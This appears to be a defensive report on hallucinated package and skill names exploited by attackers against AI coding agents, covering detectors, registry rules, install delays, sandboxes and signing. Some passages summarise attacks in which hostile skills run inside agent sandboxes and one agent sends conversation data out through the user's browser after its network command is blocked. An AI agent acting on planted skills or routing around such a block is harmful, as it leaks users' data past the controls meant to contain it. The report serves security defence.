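Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro compared plain models with agents in *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding* (2025). Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote code for 100 web development tasks, which asked for the latest Python libraries and combined at least four specialised topics. Most answers contained no invented packages, but some of the harder tasks led to two to four.

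Claude Code and Codex, which can reason at length, search the web or run their own tests, invented about half as many names. Cursor did best after Park connected it to three MCP servers, though it still invented a few.

The comparison probably makes the agents look better than they are. Park tested them by hand on only ten tasks, chosen because the plain models had invented the most names on them. Some of those high counts would have been due to chance, so a second attempt would tend to produce fewer invented names even with the same method. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

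None of the three servers in the Cursor setup was a registry lookup, although Park describes the setup as live validation against a package index. One supplied documentation, one helped the model work through a problem in steps, and one searched the web. This may explain some of the remaining errors, such as those where Cursor took the name of a JavaScript package from a search result and used it for Python without checking PyPI.

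### Detectors that examine the package

A registry's record of a package can include its release dates, its author and a link to its source code. Two detectors from 2026 use such details to judge packages that exist.

Raj and Sahu first look the name up on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier examines ten features. Eight come from the name, such as its length and its similarity to popular packages. The other two, the number of maintainers and whether the record links to GitHub, account for 82% of the classifier's signal. A handwritten rule using only those two features did as well, with an average F1 score of 0.99 against the classifier's 0.98 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms).

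These scores come from tests with only 2 to 12 invented names per model. A package that does not exist has no maintainers and no GitHub link, so the scores may partly reflect the detector's ability to spot missing packages, which a lookup already does. Raj and Sahu add that PyPI does not show outsiders who maintains a package, so the maintainer count is usually zero. That leaves the GitHub link as the main evidence, and an attacker can add one. They did not test the detector against attackers who do.

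The detector also raises false alarms. It flagged existing packages 90 times, and 54 of those flags were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula` and three similar names. Each is the correct name to import, but the package to install has a different name. The detector reads import statements as well as install commands, so many of these warnings may have been about correct code.

Raj and Sahu's table of import names does not prevent these alarms, because the detector checks it only when PyPI has no package with that name. They chose this order so that an attacker could not get a malicious package approved automatically by registering an import name.

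With retries and the backup model, 228 of 300 prompts ended without a flagged name. The other 72 would have shown the user a warning. Harmless new packages are likely to trigger warnings for months, because they have few of the signs of legitimacy that the detector looks for.

Hillah and colleagues attach a probability to each warning, so a company can block the most certain cases and have a person review the rest. A name missing from PyPI gets about 98%. A package that appeared in the past 180 days and lists no author gets 30%, a figure the researchers set by judgement.

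The detector was tested on 1,734 Python programs written by six models. Of these, 244 contained an invented name, and all 244 came from prompts about obscure or made-up libraries.

| Detector | Programs flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Invented names missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup only | 225 | 215 | 95.6% | 29 of 244 |
| Lookup and package record | 235 | 215 | 91.5% | 29 of 244 |

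Checking the package record added ten warnings, all about two packages named in the prompts. Hillah and colleagues counted all ten as errors because both packages are on PyPI, and they had defined an invented name as one that is not. Under that definition, a plain lookup gets a perfect score and the extra check can only lower it. They do not know whether either package is malicious.

Ten extra warnings in 1,734 programs is a small number. But neither study measured how often its detector catches known malicious packages, so the benefit is unknown.

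### Lockfiles and approved lists

Package managers have settings that work whichever name the model suggests. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a hash, a fingerprint of the package's contents. Wiz's *Practical Package Security* explains that pinning fixes the version and the hash verifies the contents. Installing from the lockfile fetches the same files each time, so an outsider gains nothing by later publishing a version 99.0 under an internal package's name.

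However, a lockfile does not check whether the original package was the right one. If an agent adds an attacker's package, the lockfile records it, and everyone who works on the project gets it too. Nesbitt notes in *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) that agents also routinely regenerate lockfiles and install new dependencies.

According to the security company Safety, lockfiles also do not cover a tool that a developer runs once with `npx`, a package that an agent installs in a new environment, or the packages that an MCP server downloads when it first starts.

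An approved-package list is stricter, because the agent can install only packages that somebody has already accepted. It is one of the few measures that stop an attacker's package on the day it appears. Spracklen and colleagues point out that a list of every package on the registry would not help, since an attacker could add a package to it by registering a name. A list based on popularity or human review works better, but they call it blunt and reactive because someone has to keep it up to date.

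The list also does not protect against a malicious new release of an approved package unless it specifies exact versions. It covers only packages, so an agent that is barred from installing an unknown package from PyPI may still be allowed to copy an unknown repository or add a skill.

### Waiting before installing a new release

Most package managers for Python and JavaScript can now ignore releases that are younger than a set age. The delay gives security companies and other users time to find malicious code. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists the settings:

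| Package manager | Setting | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm (JavaScript) | `minimumReleaseAge` | September 2025 |
| Yarn (JavaScript) | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | September 2025 |
| Bun (JavaScript) | `minimumReleaseAge` | October 2025 |
| uv (Python) | `exclude-newer` | December 2025 for relative periods such as one week |
| pip (Python) | `--uploaded-prior-to` | January 2026 for fixed dates, later for relative periods |
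| npm (JavaScript) | `min-release-age` | February 2026 |
| Bundler (Ruby) | `cooldown` | June 2026 |

*Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) recommends that agents wait 24 to 72 hours before installing a new release. There is good evidence that waiting helps against one kind of attack, in which attackers publish through a genuine project's account and many people quickly receive the malicious release. William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day delay would have blocked most of them.

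A package under an invented name may attract only a few victims, so it could take longer for anyone to notice it. An attacker can also register the name early and wait, but the install delay applies to each version separately, so the harmful version has to sit on the registry for the whole period, where scanners can find it.

Waiting to install a release that fixes a security hole leaves users exposed for longer, so tools allow exemptions. Dependabot, GitHub's update service, now waits three days by default but lets security updates through, and Bundler users can set the waiting period to zero for a single command. An agent that writes its own install commands could do the same. Nesbitt notes that the registry or the coding platform could enforce the delay instead, which would prevent the agent from bypassing it. The community Ruby package server gem.coop already offers a version of its index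 that holds back new releases for 48 hours.

In August 2026, the Rust package manager had the feature only in experimental versions, and Go, the PHP package manager Composer and the data science package manager conda were still discussing it. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates of extensions by two hours, but it does not delay new installations, when a user or an agent is most likely to choose the wrong name.

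### Install scripts and sandboxes

npm now blocks install scripts by default, but this helps only if the agent or the user notices the wrong name before a program imports the package.

A sandbox limits the damage when all the earlier checks fail. Nesbitt recommends installing packages in an isolated environment that has no access to passwords or keys and loses its network connection after the download. Park adds that the environment should be disposable and should connect only to approved registries. A malicious package can still run there, but there is little for it to steal and nowhere to send it.

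Many tasks need more access than that. An agent needs a key to deploy a website, and an email assistant has to see the email. NanoClaw runs agents in containers, but the hostile skill in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* still worked there in every run. NanoClaw's developers replied that this was expected. They designed NanoClaw to keep an attacker inside the container and away from the host computer, and they assume that anyone who controls an agent can take all the data the agent can reach.

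Network rules can also have gaps. ZeroClaw blocked the command that the hostile skill used to send data out, but the agent then sent the conversation through the user's web browser.

A sandbox also does not remove the attacker's package from the project's list of dependencies. If the user accepts the agent's code, the package will run on other developers' computers and on the company's servers, which may hold the keys that the sandbox lacked.

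### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can stop any of these attacks if the user recognises the mistake, but with default settings the prompt may not appear. In the same tests, Cline automatically approved commands that run Python programs, so the planted program needed no confirmation.

Yuan and colleagues note that when a prompt does appear, it often shows only a skill's name and not its instructions. The person therefore has little to judge the skill by.

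Approval prompts are more useful when they are rare and show evidence. Park recommends asking a person to review only new or unfamiliar packages. An application could also show a package's age and download count next to the install command. Those details alerted the engineer at Softjourn. However, an attacker who prepares early can make a package look older.

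## Name rules and reservation in registries

Checking that a package exists doesn't protect an agent once an attacker has registered the name. A registry can prevent this by blocking registration of the names that models invent. Registries already reject some names, mostly to protect well-known packages from imitation, and these rules also block some invented names.

### Names that registries refuse

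PyPI ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character. Once somebody owns `<chart-tools>`, nobody else can publish `<Chart_Tools>`. A participant in *PEP 752*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, quoted PyPI's four main reasons for refusing a new name:

| PyPI refuses a name if | What this does to an invented name |
|---|---|
| It matches a module that comes with Python | Stops an outsider from publishing a built-in module's name, which a model may try to install |
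| It is too similar to an existing project's name | Blocks inventions that closely resemble a real name |
| PyPI's administrators have prohibited it | Blocks any name the administrators know about |
| Another user has registered it without publishing anything | Blocks everyone except that user |

The prohibited list is the most flexible of these rules, because it can cover a plausible name that resembles nothing on the registry. PyPI's own example is `requirements.txt`, the usual name for a file that lists a project's packages. Users who leave out the `-r` in `pip install -r requirements.txt` ask pip for a package with that name. However, administrators can prohibit a wrong name only after they learn that people or models use it.

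npm also holds the names of malicious packages by replacing them with placeholders, which covers 13 of the names that Churilov's models suggested. Another 15 suggested names belonged to npm packages that had been unpublished, and two of those packages also had malware records. Churilov does not report whether an outsider could claim these 15.

Blocking a name after removing a package can also hurt the name's rightful user. PyPI refused a name that Apache Airflow, a project for scheduling data jobs, wanted for a new add-on. Participants in the thread thought it likely that the person who had reported the problem to Airflow had uploaded a test package under that name, and that PyPI had removed it after somebody reported it. Neither this person nor Airflow could then use the name, and Airflow had to ask PyPI's administrators to release it.

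### How many shared names the rules block

In April and May 2026, PyPI's security team and Socket reviewed Churilov's list of names that all five models had invented. Churilov has since cut the published total from 127 names to 104, so the list they reviewed is partly out of date.

Socket judged that an outsider could not use six of the 18 npm names. Four were Ember modules under a prefix that the Ember project owns, one belonged to a package that already existed, and one was an npm placeholder for removed malware. The corrected list leaves out the last two because they were not invented, which leaves 16 npm names, 12 of which an outsider could register.

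Four of the 16 shared npm names are Ember names, and they account for 148 of the 209 references to the 16 names (71%). Owned prefixes therefore already block most of these references, although all of this protection comes from one framework.

PyPI's team reported that its prohibited list and spelling rules left 41 of the disclosed names open to registration, but did not say which ones. Churilov had reported 109 PyPI names, while the stored data contained 121, so the rules blocked somewhat under two thirds. The corrections removed 33 of the 121, leaving 88, and between 8 and 41 of the open names could be among them. Churilov no longer gives a total for both registries.

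PyPI's rules matter more than npm's here, because PyPI names account for 2,490 of the 2,699 references to shared names, or 92%.

### Why similarity rules miss most invented skills

A similarity rule counts how many single-character changes separate a new name from an existing one, and typically flags a distance of one or two. Yuan and colleagues compared the skill names that models invented with 22,805 real ones and found a median distance of six. Only 9.3% of the invented names were close enough for such a rule to catch.

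The edit distances are large because models usually change whole words. If a model adds "monitoring" and a hyphen to the name of a real skill, the new name is eleven single-character changes away from the original. A person would see that the names are related, but a rule that looks for misspellings would treat them as unrelated.

Raising the limit to six changes would not solve this problem, because the registry would also have to refuse a large share of legitimate new packages. Even with a limit of two changes, most of the 104 shared package names match some registered package.

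### What owned prefixes do to invented names

If a registry lets only one owner publish under a namespace prefix, an outsider cannot register an invented name that starts with it, however plausible the rest of the name is. This protection does not depend on how similar the invented name is to existing ones.

| System | Who may publish under a prefix | Invented names that stay open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
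| npm scopes | The user or organisation with the matching account name | Names without a scope, and names in scopes nobody has claimed |
| Maven Central (Java) | Whoever proves control of a matching domain or code-hosting account | Names based on a domain or account nobody holds |
| NuGet prefixes (.NET) | The owners for whom NuGet has reserved the prefix | Names outside reserved prefixes |
| PyPI namespaces (accepted proposal) | Organisations that hold the prefix | Names outside reserved prefixes |
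| Official MCP registry | Whoever proves control of a matching GitHub account or domain | Servers under an account or domain nobody holds |

On npm, the scope is part of the package name, as in `@google-cloud/storage`, and it protects users only if they or their agents include it. Lev and Potiuk (2024) point out in *PEP 752*, the proposal that the forum thread discusses, that a user told to install `bar` from the namespace `foo` has to choose `@foo/bar` rather than `foo-bar`. Attackers have exploited the mistake of choosing `foo-bar`, which Neupane and colleagues catalogued as scope confusion.

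Maven Central and the MCP registry use names based on reversed domain names, such as `com.example` for the owner of `example.com`. A publisher has to show control of the domain or account, so an outsider cannot add an invented server to a well-known company's namespace. But models also invent account names. In 27% of queries about recent GitHub projects, the models in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* named an account that did not exist. An attacker can create such an account and pass the ownership check. Domains also expire, and a participant in the Python forum thread asked what a registry should do when somebody else buys one.

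NuGet introduced prefix reservation in October 2017. The NuGet team explains in Microsoft's *Package identity and trust* that users had found it hard to tell who had produced a package. NuGet now rejects uploads under a reserved prefix from anyone who does not own the prefix, but owners of packages that already used it can still publish updates. According to Microsoft's *Package ID prefix reservation*, people can dispute a reservation they think breaks the rules.

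Many important packages already follow a prefix convention. *package name prefixes* (2026) found that 74% of the NuGet packages that one index marks as critical start with `Microsoft.` or `System.`. Among the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, RubyGems and Rust's crates.io, 69% to 80% either share a prefix with a cluster of packages or gave a large cluster its name. Reserving these prefixes would block invented names that use them.

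### PyPI's plan for namespaces

Lev and Potiuk proposed a version of NuGet's approach for PyPI. An organisation would reserve a prefix such as `foo`, which would cover `foo` itself and every name that starts with `foo-`, but not `foobar`. PyPI would refuse new projects under the prefix from anyone else. Installers would need no changes, because package names would look the same.

When a new product appears, users expect the monitoring company Datadog to support it eventually and may look for a Datadog package under the obvious name. Datadog cannot register a name for every product in advance, so an attacker can register that name first. Names invented by models create a similar problem. A reserved prefix would cover both kinds of names at once.

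PEP 752 has been accepted, according to Python Enhancement Proposals' *Packaging PEPs*, though PyPI may not have implemented it yet. PEP 755, which would set PyPI's policy for deciding who gets a prefix, is still under consideration. PEP 708, which was meant to reduce dependency confusion between registries, has been rejected.

The draft policy on the Python Enhancement Proposals site would let only organisations apply to reserve a prefix and would give paying ones priority in review. An applicant would have to be using the prefix already, and the prefix would have to identify them clearly. Common words such as "tool" would not qualify. These conditions protect newcomers but leave many of the generic names that models invent unreserved.

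Some Python developers object to the plan. One critic in *PEP 752* said that it places corporations above volunteers and gives PyPI's administrators more work. A participant in *PEP 752* asked what would happen to a prefix if its owner went bankrupt without passing it on. Lev and Potiuk exclude individuals because many people would want the same prefixes and no registry has enough staff to check an unlimited number of applicants. At one point in the discussion, PyPI already had 9,800 organisation requests waiting.

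### What it would cost to reserve the names

Defenders could also register the invented names before attackers do. Some companies already do this with their internal package names. A participant in the forum thread found 1,272 empty PyPI packages that one company had published solely to prevent dependency confusion.

Registering packages and skills is free. The table assumes that each domain costs $10 a year.

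| Names to reserve | Yearly fees | Share of inventions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 104 package names that all five models invented | None | 42% of invented references in Churilov's study |
| 500 most frequent invented skill names | None | 57% of invented recommendations in one repetition test |
| 250,000 domains, by Unit 42's published count | $2.5 million | Unknown |
| 87,630 domains, the most that Unit 42's breakdown allows | About $876,000 | Unknown |

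Reserving the 104 package names on the shared list would give the most protection per name, and the registries' rules already block some of them. If a model invents 4% of the packages it names, reserving all 104 would reduce the share that an attacker could exploit to about 2.3%. Covering the rest of the sample would take another 2,178 names, and the sample includes only five models and one set of prompts. Spracklen and colleagues collected 205,474 distinct invented names from 16 older models, nearly 2,000 times as many as the shared list contains.

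Frequency is also a poor guide to which names attackers choose. The one invented name in Churilov's study known to have carried malware after the models wrote it was not among the 104 shared names. Reserving those names in April 2026 would have stopped the registration of one empty package in six months.

For skills, the 57% is probably too high, because it comes from repeating the same 500 prompts. The larger experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives a less favourable result. It produced 6,212 recommendations of invented skills, and about 950 of them were for the 410 names that came from more than one system. The other 5,259 names were recommended about once each, so after the shared names, each further reservation would cover about one more recommendation in that sample. These figures rely on the study's total of 5,669 names, which does not match its own table.

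Reserving a skill name on one registry also does not stop an attacker from using it elsewhere. In the demonstration by Yuan and colleagues, Claude Code found the planted skill by searching GitHub, where any account can publish a skill under any name. Yuan and colleagues still recommend reserving the names that recur most, but only as a supplement to exact lookups by the agent.

Domains are the only group that would cost a substantial amount to register. Spread evenly over the 913 brands in Unit 42's study, the cost would be about $960 to $2,740 a year per brand. A large bank could easily afford this, but a small credit union might not be able to, and models are more likely to get small institutions' addresses wrong. Unit 42 does not report how often its models repeated each domain, so nobody can tell how much protection registration would provide. The owner also has to keep paying, because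 an attacker can buy a domain that lapses.

### Who would hold the names

Individual researchers have held some names so far, such as Lanyado with `huggingface-cli` and Eriksen with `react-codeshift`. This works only while the researcher controls the account. The names were unregistered, so the researchers did not need the registry's agreement, and an attacker could have taken them the same way.

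It is better for the registry to hold a name, because it can refuse the name without publishing anything under it. The installation then fails, and the agent learns that the package does not exist. An empty placeholder installs successfully, so the wrong name can remain in the project's files, as it did when Alibaba's installation instructions for GraphTranslator included Lanyado's empty package.

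*Beware of Agentic Botnets* suggests a third method, in which the platform reserves likely wrong names and redirects them to the genuine resource. This works when a request gives the right repository name and the wrong owner, but many invented packages and skills have no obvious original to redirect to.

A registry would also need to keep its list of reserved names private, since publishing it would show attackers which kinds of names models invent. Lev and Potiuk's draft allows hidden reservations. Each of these would block every longer name that starts with the same prefix, so they are poorly suited to reserving a single invented name.

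PyPI has little staff time for this work. *Bernát Gábor's Recap of the 2026 Python Packaging Summit*, in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, reports that the number of new projects has grown 3.1-fold since 2024, while PyPI has funding for one full-time safety engineer. AI companies could supply lists of names that their models invent, but a registry would still have to answer complaints and decide which names to refuse.

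### The cost to honest newcomers

A name that a model is likely to generate is also one that a person might choose for a new project. Between April and November 2026, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study. Reserving all 2,282 would have blocked one package known to be malicious and 24 others. Churilov did not inspect 22 of those 24, so some may also be harmful, but most could be ordinary projects.

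The harm grows when a reservation covers a whole prefix. The number of PyPI packages starting with `mcp-` rose from 2 in 2023 to 3,022 by mid-2026, and many different publishers own them. Reserving that prefix for one organisation would stop others from using the obvious name for a new MCP server. PyPI's draft rule against common prefixes would probably block such a reservation.

Yuan and colleagues found that 851 invented skill names match a package on PyPI or npm. If ClawHub permanently reserved these names, the packages' developers could not publish official skills under them. An appeals process would solve this but would need staff.

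For GitHub, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* suggests abolishing owner names or preventing different owners from using the same repository name. An address with the wrong owner would then usually not lead to a repository. But many unrelated projects share a short name, and people who fork a project normally keep its name. The first person to use a name would also own it across GitHub, and that person could be an attacker.

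### Who should fix the problem

The companies involved received the findings of *Beware of Agentic Botnets* between February and May 2026, and most of those that replied said the problem was in someone else's product.

| Organisation | Date of reply | Response and reason |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Out of scope, because the risk comes from models and agents, and anyone may create a repository under a free name |
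| Cursor | 23 March | Not eligible for a bounty, because its programme excludes prompt injection, including requests to copy an untrusted repository |
| Google | 22 April | Filed a bug with a product team, which would decide whether to fix it |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Out of scope, because the programme excludes what models write unless it directly harms an OpenAI service |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | Out of scope, because a trusted user had installed the skill |
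| Anthropic | 7 May | Out of scope, because the programme excludes model errors and the tested applications belonged to other companies |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Accepted that wrong names are a supply-chain risk and was considering changes |

These replies mostly concern whether the report qualifies under a bug bounty programme. A company can reject a report on those grounds and still change its product. Anthropic directed the researchers to a separate address for problems with model behaviour, but they had received no answer from it when they wrote the paper.

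GitHub can reasonably argue that its site worked as designed. No attacker broke into an account or bypassed a control, and a rule that stopped people from taking unused names would affect all GitHub users. GitHub also cannot see what the user asked the agent for, but the agent application can.

Cursor and OpenClaw gave weaker reasons. Both assume the user chose to trust the attacker's resource. In the experiments, the user asked for a genuine project or skill, but the application turned that request into a different address and never fetched what the user had trusted. OpenClaw's policy makes sense for a user who knowingly installs a bad skill, but here the mistake happened before installation.

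ClawHub replied that the wrong identifier is a problem for the agent application, while the malicious content is a problem for the marketplace. It argued that an attacker who registers a name still has to get past its automated reviews and scans. Trail of Bits has since reported that its own malicious test skills passed ClawHub's scanner, so this barrier is unreliable.

Besides changing how agents install skills, ClawHub was considering reserving high-risk alternative names and checking new skills more strictly for similarity to existing ones. The similarity check would miss most invented names. Reserving names would help with popular skills that agents repeatedly misname. For ClawHub's second most downloaded skill, for example, reserving one name would have covered 38 of the 40 installation attempts in the experiments.

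Products may have changed since these replies. Cursor's command-line agent was more accurate for some requests in April 2026, shortly after the company rejected the report, but the researchers do not link the improvement to their findings.

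## Signatures and proof of publisher

An attacker who gets a name past the registry's rules can publish a package under it that passes every cryptographic check. A signature shows who published a file, but an agent that installs a package by name also needs to know who should have published it, which the signature doesn't contain.

### What a signature binds together

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) defines software signing as binding a verifiable identity to a particular file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), a successful check is evidence that nobody has changed the file since it was signed and that the signer controlled the private key at that time.

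A package's signature may not come from its author. npm signs every package on its public registry with its own key, so the signature does not show who wrote the package. The signature covers the package's name, version and file hash, and npm's *About registry signatures* explains that this protects users against a mirror or proxy that alters packages in transit.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement that links a file to a source repository and to the automated build that produced it.

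PyPI used to accept signatures that authors made with their own long-lived PGP keys. It stopped in May 2023, after an investigation found that most of them could not be matched to a public key or otherwise verified.

### Publishing and checking with Sigstore

Sigstore is a public signing service that lets publishers sign with an account instead of a key they have to look after. PyPI combines it with trusted publishing, in which a project's automated build uploads releases without a stored password. PyPI describes the upload, and Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram (2024), in *PEP 740*, set the format of the attestations. On GitHub, a release goes through these steps:

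1. The project's owner tells PyPI which repository and which workflow (a script that GitHub runs automatically) may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it an identity token, a short-lived signed message that contains the names of the repository and workflow.
3. PyPI compares the token with the owner's settings. If they match, it returns an upload credential that expires after 15 minutes.
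4. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key, with an identity token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a short-lived certificate that binds the key to the repository and workflow.
5. The workflow signs a statement containing the package's filename and hash, records the signature in Sigstore's public log, Rekor, and can then discard the private key.
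6. PyPI checks the attestation and refuses the upload if the check fails.

Anyone who downloads the package can repeat the check. The signature must be valid, the filename and hash must match the file, and the certificate must come from an authority the checker already trusts. The certificate must also belong to an appropriate publisher. Woodruff and colleagues give the example of the trusted publisher that uploaded the package, and whoever registered the package name chose that publisher.

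npm's version also uses Sigstore. Its provenance statement includes the exact source commit and the build file. If a project uses trusted publishing with a public repository and a public package, npm produces the statement automatically, according to npm's *Trusted publishers*. PyPI's default attestation is narrower and shows only which trusted publisher uploaded the file.

The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023) points out that provenance does not tie a package to a verified person. It identifies an account on the build system, and anyone can open one.

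### A correctly signed package under the wrong name

Suppose models often recommend `<chart-helper>`, a package nobody has published. An attacker puts malicious code in a new GitHub repository, registers the name on PyPI with that repository as the trusted publisher, and releases the package with an attestation. An agent then tries to install it.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
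| Hash | The downloaded file and the hash on the registry | Match, because the registry holds the attacker's file |
| Signature | The signed statement, the certificate and the file | Valid, because the attacker's workflow signed this file |
| Publisher | The account in the certificate and the package's trusted publisher | Match, because the attacker chose the trusted publisher |
| Provenance, if the attacker includes it | The file and its stated source and build | Correct, because the attacker's repository really did produce the file |
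| Public log | The signature and Sigstore's records | Present, because the attacker used Sigstore normally |
| Expected publisher | The account in the certificate and one the user recorded earlier | No match, but only if the user has a record |

The first five checks find nothing because the attacker has not forged anything. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for attestations makes the same point with a harmless sample package. The package's attestation proves that the file came unmodified from a certain GitHub repository, but users still have to decide whether they trust that repository.

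Rebuilding the package from its source would not expose the attacker either, because the source contains the malicious code and the rebuilt copy would too. Someone would have to read the source code to find it.

The same approach works on npm, but the attacker has to upload the first release another way because npm allows a trusted publisher only for a package that already exists. npm's website shows a green check mark next to any version with provenance. A user who takes the mark as approval would approve the attacker's package. OpenSSF advises registries to show that provenance exists without suggesting that the package is trustworthy.

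### Recording the right publisher in advance

The last check in the table works because the attacker cannot get a certificate for somebody else's repository. It requires a record, not written by the attacker, of which repository the releases should come from. ONNX, a project that maintains a file format for machine-learning models, names `onnx/onnx` as that repository in its documentation and gives a command that checks a downloaded file against it. The command belongs to a separate program, so pip does not run it during installation.

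*Ideas for client side package provenance checks*, a discussion among Python developers, includes a suggestion to name the publisher in the install command, as in `azure-cli from microsoft`. The installation would fail if the package belonged to someone else. The options discussed for identifying publishers are email addresses and account names, though using email addresses might require PyPI to validate them more strictly.

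Checking a package's signature against a publisher named in the install command would help a person who knows the publisher. If an agent writes the command, the model may supply the publisher from memory too, and models often name the wrong owner for recent GitHub projects. Many correct installations would then fail, and an attacker who owned both the invented package and the invented account could pass the check. An attacker could not pass if the model named a real company, so the check would give some protection against packages that imitate those of well-known firms.

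A pinned hash is stricter than a signature because it accepts only one exact file, regardless of who published it. Like a lockfile, though, it does not show whether the agent picked the right package.

An organisation can also set a policy for all its machines. Requiring provenance for every package would let `<chart-helper>` through. Listing the permitted publisher for each package would stop it, but the list needs upkeep, as an approved-package list does.

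### The first installation

Without a list, an installer can record the first publisher it sees for a name and warn if a later release comes from another. This approach, called trust on first use, assumes that the first publisher was the right one. In an attack that uses an invented name, the first publisher is the attacker, so the attacker's later releases would match the record and the warning would appear only if somebody else took over the package.

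In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) measured how a related rule performs in pnpm. The rule, which users have to switch on, refuses a release that has weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. pnpm 10 ranks a trusted publisher as the strongest evidence, followed by provenance, then no evidence.

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of existing npm and PyPI packages. pnpm's rule flagged 17 of the releases, all in the five incidents where the package already had provenance or attestations. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own. For 13 releases, provenance from any repository the attacker controlled would have been enough, because pnpm checks only whether evidence is present, not whose it is.

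The rule works only if a package has earlier releases to compare with. Of 1,654 compromised npm packages, only 289 (17.5%) had a release with provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack. The 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns dominate the data. A package with a newly registered name has no earlier release, so the rule cannot flag it.

Remembering publishers also produces false alarms. pnpm's rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One release caused 14 of the 16 failures. It was a security fix for an older version of the widely used package semver, and a maintainer had published it by hand.

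A stricter rule that requires the full certificate identity to stay the same across releases would have raised an alarm for 75.8% of packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases. This is mainly because the identity includes the Git branch or tag, which often changes between releases. Ignoring the branch and tag lowers the share to 13.9%. Santos-Grueiro recommends requiring the same repository and workflow file but accepting any tag.

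OpenSSF recommends that registries themselves compare releases and refuse any that changes its source repository or drops provenance, unless the maintainers announced the change beforehand. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 19 of 188 packages that had published stable releases with provenance or an attestation later published one without, so npm and PyPI do not generally enforce this rule.

### Attacks that signing can expose

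Signing works best when the user has chosen the right package but somebody has tampered with it. Registry signatures reveal a file that a mirror has changed. Attestations reveal a change made at any point after the build, including on PyPI itself.

Attestations can expose a release that did not come from the project's usual source. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. Two came through the project's own build workflow, so the attestation system did not flag them. The attackers uploaded the other two with a stolen access token, and these lacked the attestations that earlier releases had. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* credits attestations with helping during the incident.

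Even with a correct record of the expected publisher, checking a release against it cannot catch malicious versions that attackers publish through the project's own trusted publisher. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 such versions of 46 npm packages.

In the litellm attack of March 2026, the attacker bypassed the project's release process and uploaded malicious files directly to PyPI. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* uses the attack to explain the value of attestations. But litellm had not published attestations before the attack, so their absence from the malicious files would not have stood out. The project adopted them afterwards.

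Checking the recorded publisher would also catch the dependency confusion variant that Bagmar and Saraf tested, in which an extra registry offers a copy of a popular package. The attacker can copy the code but cannot sign as the genuine project. Similarly, an impostor who publishes a package under a name close to a company's cannot get a certificate for the company's repository. Both defences work only if the installer or the user compares the signer with the expected publisher.

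Proof of publisher is harder to establish when an account name changes hands. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for trusted publishing warns that if a GitLab account disappears and a stranger creates one with the same name, PyPI will accept the stranger's identity tokens. PyPI has some protection against this on GitHub. The example record in PEP 740 includes the GitHub owner's numeric ID as well as the name, and a re-created account would have a different ID.

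Provenance should also let people check that a package matches its public source code. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io. Of the packages without attestations that they could rebuild, 52.9% (npm) to 87.4% (crates.io) matched the published version closely enough. Most of the mismatches they analysed had innocent causes, such as a different version of a build tool, so a mismatch is poor evidence of tampering. Using the recorded provenance instead of guessing the source commit raised the share of verified packages by at most 3.6 percentage points.

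### MCP servers, tools and skills

An MCP server installed from npm or PyPI is an ordinary package and can carry the same attestations, which cover the files in the package. A remote server sends its tool descriptions over the network and can change them at any time, so package attestations do not cover them. A skill that an agent copies from GitHub does not pass through npm or PyPI, so their checks do not apply to it.

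Signing a tool's definition would bind its name, description and inputs to an account, so an agent application could detect a change to the definition or the account. A valid signature would not show that a server is trustworthy the first time an application connects to it, because a hostile server can sign its own tools correctly. The first installation of a package has the same problem.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* proposes a different signature for AI packages that proves which registry distributed them. This addresses dependency confusion, because an outsider's copy of an internal package would carry the public registry's signature instead of the company's. It would not protect against a package published under an invented name on the public registry, because that package would come from the expected registry but the wrong publisher.

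The paper lists only two existing systems with this kind of signature: NuGet, where signing is optional and installers do not enforce it by default, and Hex, the registry for the Elixir and Erlang languages. npm's registry signature appears to serve much the same purpose.

### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

The share of packages with attestations depends heavily on which packages the researchers count.

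| What the figure covers | Share with an attestation or equivalent |
|---|---|
| All packages on each of four registries, latest release, 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Uploads to PyPI during 2025 | 17% |
| Random npm packages that release regularly, 2024 to 2026 | 25.9% |
| Popular npm packages that release regularly, 2024 to 2026 | 51.4% |

The range in the first row, from Solarin and colleagues, covers the many packages whose owners no longer update them. The upload figure, from PyPI (2025), counts a project every time it publishes a file, which gives active projects more weight. The npm shares come from Santos-Grueiro, who included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years.

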